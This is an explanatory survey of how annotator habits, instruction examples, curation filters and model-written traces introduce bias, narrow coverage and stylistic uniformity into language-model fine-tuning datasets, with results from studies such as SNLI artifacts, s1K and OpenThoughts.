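# Annotation bias, narrow coverage and stylistic homogenisation in demonstration datasets for language models

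## What demonstration datasets are and how models are trained on them

A demonstration dataset is a collection of prompts, each paired with a response for a language model to imitate. Each pair is called a demonstration. Some datasets hold a thousand demonstrations and others more than a million. Developers use these datasets to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and, since 2025, also to teach models to reason at length before they answer. The model takes on the habits of whoever wrote the responses along with their content. Three faults in the data therefore matter for the finished model: annotation bias (patterns that come from the writers or their instructions), narrow coverage (too small a range of tasks or subjects) and stylistic homogenisation (too little variety in how the responses read).

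In an invented demonstration, the prompt reads "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 39 rolls. How many remain?" The response begins with "Six trays of 8 rolls make 48 rolls. The baker sells 39, and 48 − 39 = 9. Check: 39 + 9 = 48." and ends with "9 rolls remain." The written steps leading to the answer are called a reasoning trace. Researchers also use this term for a whole demonstration of this kind, and many papers use "chain of thought" instead.

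### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of general text. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the responses in a set of demonstrations. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training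 makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a reward model, which is a second network that predicts which response people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as comparison with the known answer to a maths problem.

SFT works by reducing a number called the loss. For one demonstration the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

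Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written $\theta$, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier response tokens. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign turns the sum into a positive penalty. Training averages this penalty over the dataset and adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to reduce it. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss in this form. For reasoning data, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts the trace and the answer together as the response, so the model trains on every written step as well as the result.

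A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Suppose the base model would most likely begin the baker's problem with "First", and gives "Six" a probability of only 0.01. SFT then pushes the model hard towards "Six", although both openings lead to nine rolls. The formula does not distinguish tokens that state the answer from tokens that reflect the writer's style, and style takes up far more of the text. The maths demonstrations used to fine-tune the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 average 6,094 tokens (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), of which the result takes only a handful.

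### Who writes the demonstrations

At first, people wrote the solutions in reasoning datasets. Two mathematics datasets from 2021 set the pattern. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 high-school competition problems with step-by-step solutions and set aside 7,500 of them for training. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had people write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions. They told the writers to explain as much of their work as possible but let them choose the wording.

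On GSM8K, a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it was trained to write out a solution before answering, and 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer alone. On the harder MATH problems, training on full solutions raised accuracy by a tenth in relative terms, but the models of 2021 did worse when they had to write out a solution before answering.

Demonstrations for general assistants came from contractors. To build InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset held about 13,000 training prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors, who also wrote the responses. More than 96% of the data was in English. The contractors then ranked model outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward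 model for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the training mostly reflected the preferences of the contractors and of OpenAI's own researchers.

Companies often kept demonstration data to themselves, so a group of open-source developers recruited volunteers to create an open dataset. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 people. Contributors wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, and rated and ranked one another's replies. All but 8,576 of the messages came from people, though the organisers acknowledged that some users may have entered text with automated tools. English and Spanish dominate,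 and a small number of contributors supplied a significant share of the messages. Kilcher and colleagues say they started the project partly because most open datasets already consisted of instructions generated by language models.

The turn to model-written reasoning traces came with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI argued that human-written traces are hard to produce at scale, introduce cognitive biases, and cap a model's performance at the level of the human examples. The company therefore first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a set format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

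Human annotators returned at this stage in a small but influential role, rewriting some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek gave these to a language model as examples for rewriting more traces, and people checked the output. R1's training began with thousands of these demonstrations. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the improved model answer a large set of reasoning prompts several times each and kept only the correct responses, about 600,000 in all. It then added general material such as writing and factual questions, much of it from an earlier DeepSeek model's data, which brought the final SFT set to 804,745 demonstrations. Mathematics and code make up 75% of the set.

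DeepSeek also used R1's output to train smaller models. In this process, called distillation, a student model trains on demonstrations written by a teacher model. Others soon adopted the method. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the typical replication dataset as maths or coding problems with one or more checked traces from R1.

Two of the best-known distilled datasets are s1K and OpenThoughts. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) built s1K for their paper *s1* by selecting 1,000 questions and taking both traces and answers from Google's Gemini Thinking Experimental. Their grader judged 53.6% of the responses correct, but they kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning more than the results. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME, a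 US mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 50.0%. OpenThoughts is far larger, with 1.2 million examples in its third version. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared several teachers and chose QwQ-32B because its students scored 1.9 percentage points higher in code and 2.6 higher in maths than R1's did, although R1 itself scored higher on average. A stronger model is therefore not always a better teacher. Hwang and colleagues were still using both datasets in 2026.

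Cost is one reason for the change, but there is also evidence that student models learn more from model-written traces. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on solutions to MATH problems. The model scored 17% on the test when trained on human solutions and 23% when trained on solutions from a larger Gemma model. They attribute the difference to the synthetic text being closer to what the small model would already generate.

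By 2026 a typical large dataset mixed human and model-written material. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes instruction datasets in which models supply much of the range of skills and formats, while people write the first seed examples and spot-check the rest. The instructions given to the writing model have become long. One prompt printed in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tells the model to plan how its examples will vary in topic, framing, length, register and structure, and to avoid format templates that would teach the student model to recite a fixed pattern. People can also contribute by choosing among responses. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the two kinds of data under a fixed budget, and built its human SFT set from the preferred responses in existing preference datasets.

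Developers still pay for a great deal of human writing, increasingly from professionals. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys that rate in October. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, then an ideal response to each, then a detailed checklist of what made the response ideal.

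凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the article, reports that each of these tasks took several hours. It also explains that AI companies pay professionals to write down the standards because no objective test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, whereas a computer can test whether a program runs. The headcounts and pay figures combine demonstrations, checklists and grading, so they don't show how many demonstrations people still write. Still, human work seems to have moved towards fields where software cannot check the answer.

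### Three faults and how they differ

Annotation bias is a regularity in the data that comes from who wrote it or from the instructions they had, rather than from the task. A clear example is the word "I" in R1's reasoning, which isn't needed to solve an equation. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 uses "I" more often because DeepSeek-AI wanted a first-person style that users would find engaging and prepared the early demonstrations accordingly. Calling this a bias doesn't imply bad intentions. DeepSeek chose the style deliberately and acknowledged that it might lead users to trust the model more than they should.

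Coverage is the range of tasks, subjects, languages, viewpoints and solution methods in a dataset. It is narrow when the dataset leaves out much of what the model will encounter in use. Narrow coverage can occur without uniform wording. In GSM8K, for example, the writers used their own styles, but no problem needs more than early algebra. Cobbe and colleagues set that limit deliberately, and it is a fault only if someone relies on the dataset to teach reasoning in general.

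Stylistic homogenisation is a loss of variety in wording, structure or manner of reasoning, in a dataset or in a model's output. DeepSeek-AI published three sample demonstrations from R1's fine-tuning data: a competition maths problem, a small Python class and a short poem about tentacles. All three reasoning traces open with "Alright" or "Okay" and use "Hmm" within a few sentences. The samples illustrate a uniform style across very different subjects, though three are too few to show how common it is among all 800,000.

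Detecting each fault also takes different evidence. To find annotation bias, one has to know something about the writers or their instructions, or compare the data with what other writers produce. Narrow coverage can be found by comparing the data with a list of what users ask for, and homogenisation by comparing the responses with each other. A single pattern can involve two faults. For example, R1's use of "I" starts as annotation bias and adds to homogenisation once it appears in hundreds of thousands of traces. Fixing one fault can also leave another in place. s1K covers 50 subject areas, for instance, but a single Gemini model wrote all of its traces.

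## How annotators and their instructions leave patterns in the data

Human writers leave patterns in a dataset in three main ways: they take shortcuts to finish sooner, a handful of them write most of the examples, and they all pick up features of the examples in the instructions. The best controlled evidence on all three dates from 2018 to 2022. It covers small models, with fewer than a billion parameters, and the question-answering and inference datasets that developers used to train and test models on understanding text. Most of the writers were crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers know much less about these patterns in the long responses that teach an assistant how to answer.

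### Shortcuts

In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For SNLI, a large inference dataset from 2015, crowdworkers saw a photo caption (the premise) and had to write three new sentences (hypotheses). One had to be definitely true given the caption (labelled entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Since the label describes how two sentences relate, nobody should be able to work it out from the hypothesis alone.

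Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied source texts, it scored about 53% against a baseline of 35%. They called the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts.

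To find the words that gave the label away, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and each label $c$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w, c)$ is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are their separate probabilities. The result is zero if the word is unrelated to the label. With three equally common labels, a word that occurred only in contradictions would score $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count so that very rare words would not rank highest.

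The top words suggest how the crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. For neutral sentences, they added a cause or purpose that the caption didn't mention. For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% contained only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, so some workers had apparently written them by deleting words. None of the telltale words is very frequent, so the classifier's score came from many small habits rather than a single one.

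Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard questions may also be difficult for other reasons, so reliance on artifacts may not explain the whole gap. Deleting the examples that contain artifacts doesn't solve the problem. If one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a new clue.

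Other inference datasets have artifacts like SNLI's. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten inference datasets. Researchers still use SNLI with its artifacts intact. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words that a hypothesis-only model most strongly linked to contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

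The studies above inferred shortcuts from the finished text. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) instead recorded people while they wrote. They had 73 Mechanical Turk workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, asked them to make the questions hard, and logged their time and keystrokes. For each worker they measured signs of low effort, such as spending little time, copying from the passage, reusing the same wording, or typing the correct answer as the first option. Most of these signs correlated moderately with the workers' scores on cognitive reflection tests, which use puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

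Malaviya and colleagues tested the questions on models given only part of the input. A model that never saw the passage answered 42% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These models did better on questions by the workers who took the most shortcuts. Those questions were also worse for training. A model trained on questions from the third of workers with the highest combined shortcut score got 83.4% of the remaining questions right, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. Accuracy dropped in this way for six of the seven shortcut measures, by about 3 points or more for five of them and by less than a point for the sixth, typing the correct answer first.

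Neither the length of the passage nor the number of questions a worker had already written predicted shortcuts. But each worker was supposed to write at most 32 questions, so the experiment couldn't show much about fatigue over weeks of work.

### A few prolific writers

Dataset makers often screen crowdworkers, keep the best and give them most of the work. This improves the average example, but it also means that a few people write much of the dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three datasets that record who wrote each example. The five most productive writers produced about 70% of CommonsenseQA, a set of 11,096 everyday-knowledge questions, and about 53% of OpenBookQA, which has 5,457 science questions. The top five wrote about 22% of MultiNLI, which has more than 400,000 examples by 380 people.

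Geva and colleagues first added the writer's identity to each example as an extra input to BERT, a widely used language model of the time. This information could help only if writers had habits related to the answers. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was small enough to be due to chance.

A model can often identify who wrote an example from the text alone. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to pick out the five most prolific writers, and it achieved F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA. (F1 combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with the share of its attributions that are correct; 1 is perfect.) The score was 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. Scores stayed below 0.5 on MultiNLI, where the work was spread more widely.

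A model may learn to handle particular writers and do worse with everyone else. To test this, Geva and colleagues evaluated models on questions by people who had written none of the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size for all five groups of unseen writers. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the groups were very small, and the one with the largest drop had written only about 44 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in roughly half of the tests, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI.

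Geva and colleagues tested whether some writers simply ask harder questions. They took one prolific writer's questions as the test set and moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training data, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were simply harder, this should have made little difference. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top writers. On MultiNLI it barely changed, so differences in accuracy between writers there probably do reflect difficulty. MultiNLI is much larger than the other two datasets and less dominated by a few writers, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

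### The examples in the instructions

Some of the patterns in SNLI may have come from its guidelines, which gave workers an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors." In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most closely tied to entailment. The neutral example added the phrase "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses became a mark of neutral sentences. Gururangan and colleagues thought the example had probably primed the workers.

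Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same effect, which they named instruction bias, in 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. They obtained the crowdworkers' instructions, which contained about eight examples on average. For each dataset, they searched the examples by hand for repeated sequences of at least two words, merged close variants and kept the most frequent as the dominant pattern. They then counted how often that pattern appeared in the questions the workers wrote.

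On average, 72.7% of a dataset's instruction examples and 60.5% of its collected data shared the dominant pattern. All three examples for the event-duration part of MC-TACO, a dataset about time, began with "how long", as did 87.6% of the questions that workers wrote for it. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can tell whom or what a phrase refers to, questions like "What is the name…" made up 36% of the instruction examples and nearly 60% of the data. Workers amplified the dominant pattern in five datasets, including Quoref. These five had relatively many instruction examples, so adding more examples doesn't seem to prevent the problem on its own.

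Some of these patterns may come from the task rather than the instructions. A question about duration will naturally begin with "how long", and in four of the 14 datasets the dominant pattern is just "What" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which is a common way to ask something in English. Parmar and colleagues replied that people can ask about duration in other ways, such as "For how much time…", and that datasets with similar purposes have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. For example, QASC and HotpotQA both require a model to combine several facts, but "What is" dominates in QASC, while "which" or "what" after an optional preposition ("In which…") dominates in HotpotQA.

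They also ran a small experiment in which graduate students in language processing wrote questions for the MC-TACO and Quoref tasks, following instructions either with or without the examples. The share of duration questions that used "how long" was 68% with examples and 38% without. For Quoref, the share of "What is the name" questions was 32% with examples and 8% without. Without the examples, the number of distinct patterns rose from 4 to 10 for duration questions and from 5 to 9 for Quoref.

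The percentages are rough because only ten people took part, but both sides seem partly right. Even without examples, the task led people to use "how long" in more than a third of the duration questions, and showing them examples nearly doubled that share. For Quoref, the examples seem to account for most of the pattern. Parmar and colleagues acknowledged they couldn't compare the datasets with questions people ask naturally, because they knew of no collection of such questions for complex reasoning.

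To see whether the patterns affect models, they fine-tuned models, mainly T5 and BART, on seven of the datasets. They trained one set only on questions with the dominant pattern and another on the full training data, then tested both sets on questions with and without the pattern. T5-base has 220 million parameters and T5-large has 770 million. The table gives the average relative drop in F1 (here a measure of overlap with the correct answer) from test questions with the pattern to those without it.

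| Model | Trained only on patterned questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 24.5% | 7.1% |
| T5-large | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| BART-base | 27.9% | 10.5% |
| BART-large | 22.2% | 10.4% |

The first column shows that models that saw only the pattern did not fully learn the task behind it. The second shows that the usual test scores somewhat overstated how well models had learned the task, since most test questions followed the pattern and models did better on those.

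The T5 rows overstate how much size helps. The base-size averages include DROP, a numerical reasoning dataset with a gap of 58%. Parmar and colleagues ran DROP on a separate specialised model and give no large-size result for it. Without DROP, the 24.5% average falls to about 16%. A larger T5 still roughly halves the gap, but a larger BART narrows it only slightly, and with full training data not at all. Results from two model families at two sizes are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

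Results on DROP suggest that questions outside the pattern are not simply harder. A model trained only on patterned DROP questions, such as "how many field goals", scored 31.8 on the others. With the full training set, it scored 78.9 on them, slightly higher than on the patterned ones. The model could therefore learn to answer the other questions, but it had not learned this from the patterned data.

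### From test questions to demonstrations

These results do not transfer directly to demonstrations. In most of the older datasets, crowdworkers wrote the inputs, and the model had to supply a label or a short answer. The crowdworkers' habits did damage by giving away the answer or narrowing the range of questions. The writer of a demonstration produces the output, so the model also learns to imitate the writer's habits, whether or not they help it answer.

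The prompts most closely match the older work. To train the first InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to make up diverse tasks, because customers had not yet sent many instructions of the right kind. Later prompts came largely from customers. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 from each customer and used different customers for the training and test data, much as Geva and colleagues had recommended for annotators.

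That precaution applied to the people who wrote prompts. If the 40 or so contractors had shared the 13,000 responses equally, each would have written about 325, well within the range of 100 to 1,000 examples per writer that Geva and colleagues found typical of crowdsourced datasets. The contractors had also passed the same screening test, received the same detailed instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Such measures make work more consistent, but they also give individual habits and the researchers' preferences more influence.

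About 19 of the contractors answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

OpenAssistant's volunteers were far more numerous, but they were not a cross-section of the public either. Among the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. The organisers advertised the survey on the project's Discord chat server, so it probably over-represents the most active volunteers. The website encouraged heavy contributors with points and leaderboards. Kilcher and colleagues warned that the dataset was bound to reflect its contributors' values and interests.

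Other companies recruited from a single country. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that the annotators for a DeepMind dialogue agent all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and that 81% were white.

Good evidence suggests that such differences affect people's judgements. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, compared how different groups labelled the same Wikipedia comments. Native English speakers marked 16.9% as toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. Women marked 16.4% and men 12.1%, and people over 30 marked more than younger people. Education had no statistically significant effect on how far individual annotators departed from the majority. Because the annotators were labelling other people's text, these results bear on how contractors rank or filter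 responses, but do not show how much the same groups would differ in writing an answer to a maths problem.

Instructions clearly influence demonstrations, at least when the influence is intended. OpenAssistant asked its volunteers to write assistant replies that were polite, concise and friendly. Kilcher and colleagues observed that models trained on the data were highly consistent with these guidelines, which the models had learned only through the volunteers' writing. The first-person style of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces is a more recent case. An accidental feature of an example in the instructions could presumably spread in the same way. Measuring this would require a comparison like that of Parmar and colleagues, in which some writers do the same task without seeing the examples. The 2025 experiment by Chandra and colleagues on maths solutions doesn't provide this, because it compared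 human writing as a whole with a model's and did not separate the habits of individual writers or the effect of their instructions.

### Undisclosed use of language models

Since 2023, a further complication has been that people paid to write may have a language model do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They logged keystrokes and trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The sample of 46 summaries by 44 people leaves a wide margin of error, but the keystrokes supported the classifier, which labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

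In a larger follow-up on Prolific, a site that caters to researchers, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model. In a second round with 720 workers, asking them directly not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image to prevent copying lowered the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers whose answers contained strong evidence of model use, such as pasted text from ChatGPT's interface, only 11 admitted it.

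The model-written summaries were more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity against 27.1% for the human ones. They also kept more of the abstract's essential keywords, 40.1% against 31.2%. A buyer who checked only for quality would therefore tend to keep the model's work and lose variety. Asking people not to use a model also had a drawback, because those who apparently complied kept fewer keywords.

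More recent figures vary enormously by website. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting strongly suggested it. In the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together or been the same person. The Prolific figure is far below the one from 2023, but the detection methods differed, and a five-minute opinion survey is less tempting to automate than a medical summary. Neither site's figure can be applied to screened contractors who earn a professional wage and have a supervisor.

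Xu and Malkin also found that the flagged answers were more alike in meaning. On one question about drone data, the flagged answers mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one in the other answers, but expressed them in more similar ways. Asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. Six of the 16 named Alan Turing. A demonstration dataset gathered from such writers would count as human-written but would have much of the uniformity of a distilled one.

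## What curated datasets leave out

Curation is the step in which developers choose which demonstrations to use, usually from a much larger set they have collected. A curated dataset can be narrow even if every example in it is good, because the rules that pick out good examples also determine which kinds of example remain. A rule can also widen coverage in one respect, such as subjects, while narrowing it in another, such as solution methods.

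### How s1K went from 59,029 questions to 1,000

To build s1K, Muennighoff and colleagues collected questions from 16 sources and had Gemini answer them all. More than half the questions came from NuminaMath, a collection of maths problems from websites. The rest included science olympiad problems, crossword clues, and English, law and logic questions from standardised tests. The team then filtered the questions for quality, difficulty and diversity.

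| Stage | What the filter did | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | – | 59,029 |
| Quality | Removed questions on which the request to Gemini failed | 54,116 |
| Quality | Removed formatting faults, such as references to missing images | 51,581 |
| Difficulty | Removed questions that either of two Qwen models could solve | 24,496 |
| Diversity | Sampled across topics, favouring long reasoning traces | 1,000 |

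The difficulty filter removed more than half of the remaining questions, so the student model is trained on few short answers to easy questions. The preference for long traces reduced their number further. After setting aside 384 questions from sources they trusted, Muennighoff and colleagues repeatedly picked a topic at random and drew a question from it. Within a topic, each question was half as likely to be drawn as the one with the next longer trace. The traces in s1K average about 4,700 tokens, compared with 3,600 in the full collection.

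*s1: Simple test-time scaling* used the length of reasoning traces as a sign of difficulty, but length can also be a sign of mistakes. The paper suggests that in a later test of the finished model, the longer traces were often ones where it had made a mistake and backtracked. This may partly explain why only about half of the responses in s1K are correct.

Diversity here meant variety of topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions using a classification designed for mathematics that also covers sciences such as physics and biology. The selected topics range from geometry to astronomy, but every trace is in English.

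Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1K with other selections from the same collection. A model trained on s1K scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 36.7% for one trained on 1,000 random questions and 26.7% for one trained on 1,000 questions balanced by topic without regard to difficulty. Training on all 59,000 questions gave 53.3%, one more correct answer on a 30-problem test, and took 394 hours of processor time instead of 7. Leaving out 58,000 examples made no measurable difference on this test or on the two others, which cover competition maths and PhD-level science. None of the three tests measures what the model might have learned from the law questions.

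### What three common filters remove

Many developers keep a response only if software can confirm the final answer, which favours maths and code over fields such as law. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes only problems with checkable answers, and all 817 are mathematical. An early *OpenThoughts* dataset, whose answers were also checked, had 89,000 questions on maths, 20,000 on code and 4,000 on science, plus 1,000 puzzles.

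The third OpenThoughts dataset dropped the check but kept a similar balance, with 850,000 examples in maths, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Its developers reused the second version's proportions because those proportions had worked well. They also had only 14 science sources to choose from, compared with 21 for maths and 27 for code.

They had dropped the check because it didn't help. Models trained on maths answers that a GPT model had verified averaged 40.0% across eight tests, while those trained on a random selection of the same size averaged 41.6%. In code and science, too, no filter clearly beat training on everything. This weakens the case for leaving out subjects that software can't mark, although all the evidence comes from fields where the teacher model was already strong.

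Another common rule keeps one solution per problem. One can solve a quadratic equation by factoring, completing the square or using the general formula, but under this rule the dataset includes only one method for each equation. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) compares this practice with training on several solutions per problem, chosen to differ as much as possible in their reasoning. Training on the varied solutions made the model's outputs less alike and raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

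*OpenThoughts* also tested several answers per question, keeping the total number of examples at 31,600. For maths, four answers per question worked best and sixteen came second. For code and science, the number made little difference. These answers were repeated samples from DeepSeek-R1, which may have used the same method each time, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of alternative methods.

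Finally, keeping what a judge rates highly tends to favour one format. Ye and colleagues studied correct solutions from people and several models, then selected for clear structure, gradual explanation and very frequent checking. To test these criteria, they sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels and trained a model on each. The model trained on the top level outscored the one trained on the bottom level by about 15 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 12 on MATH problems. The preferred format therefore seems useful for maths, but the levels mixed human and model writing and differed in how much they explained, so it isn't clear which feature helped. Such a dataset contains few terse solutions, which ranked lowest.

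In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an influential dataset that deliberately pairs 1,000 varied prompts with responses in a consistent style. They rejected answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person or dependent on other answers.

A judge can also mistake good presentation for a good answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA with one trained on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. On GSM8K problems, GPT-4o as judge preferred the LIMA model's answers more often, even though many were wrong. A filter based on this judge would have selected for style over accuracy, though newer judges may be better at spotting wrong arithmetic.

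### Evidence that gaps matter

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of datasets in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters, using ten English datasets. In the main comparison, each dataset supplied 1,000 examples, so size could not explain the differences. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks in maths, code, knowledge, exams and instruction-following.

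Two maths datasets improved maths scores in particular. The code dataset Magicoder improved code scores and helped on a wider range of tasks than the maths datasets did. The general-purpose datasets Alpaca and UltraChat brought fairly consistent gains. FLAN, a collection of older question-answering tasks, made models worse at most things, with the exception of Natural Questions, a benchmark whose training questions are part of FLAN. LIMA, despite its careful curation, helped less than Alpaca or UltraChat.

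However, gaps don't correspond exactly to subjects. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the base model, predicted improvement better than similarity of content between a dataset and a benchmark. The perplexity of a response with $T$ tokens is $\exp(\mathcal{L}/T)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss defined earlier. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to bring larger gains. Developers who select for low perplexity would therefore favour text similar to what the model already writes, which could leave its existing gaps unfilled. Harada and colleagues also found that two datasets could complement each other in one model and conflict in another, so a list of good datasets for one model may not suit another.

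*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines language coverage using models trained on s1K's questions with new English traces from DeepSeek-R1. The test consists of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for these models, for Qwen2.5, from which they were built, and for DeepSeek's own distilled models, which were trained on about 800,000 English and Chinese examples.

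| Model | Reasoning examples | English | Chinese | French | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | none | 82.0 | 84.0 | 67.6 | 40.4 | 50.8 |
| s1-14B | 1,000 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 55.6 | 59.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 800,000 | 83.6 | 79.6 | 74.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 79.6 | 38.0 | 14.4 |

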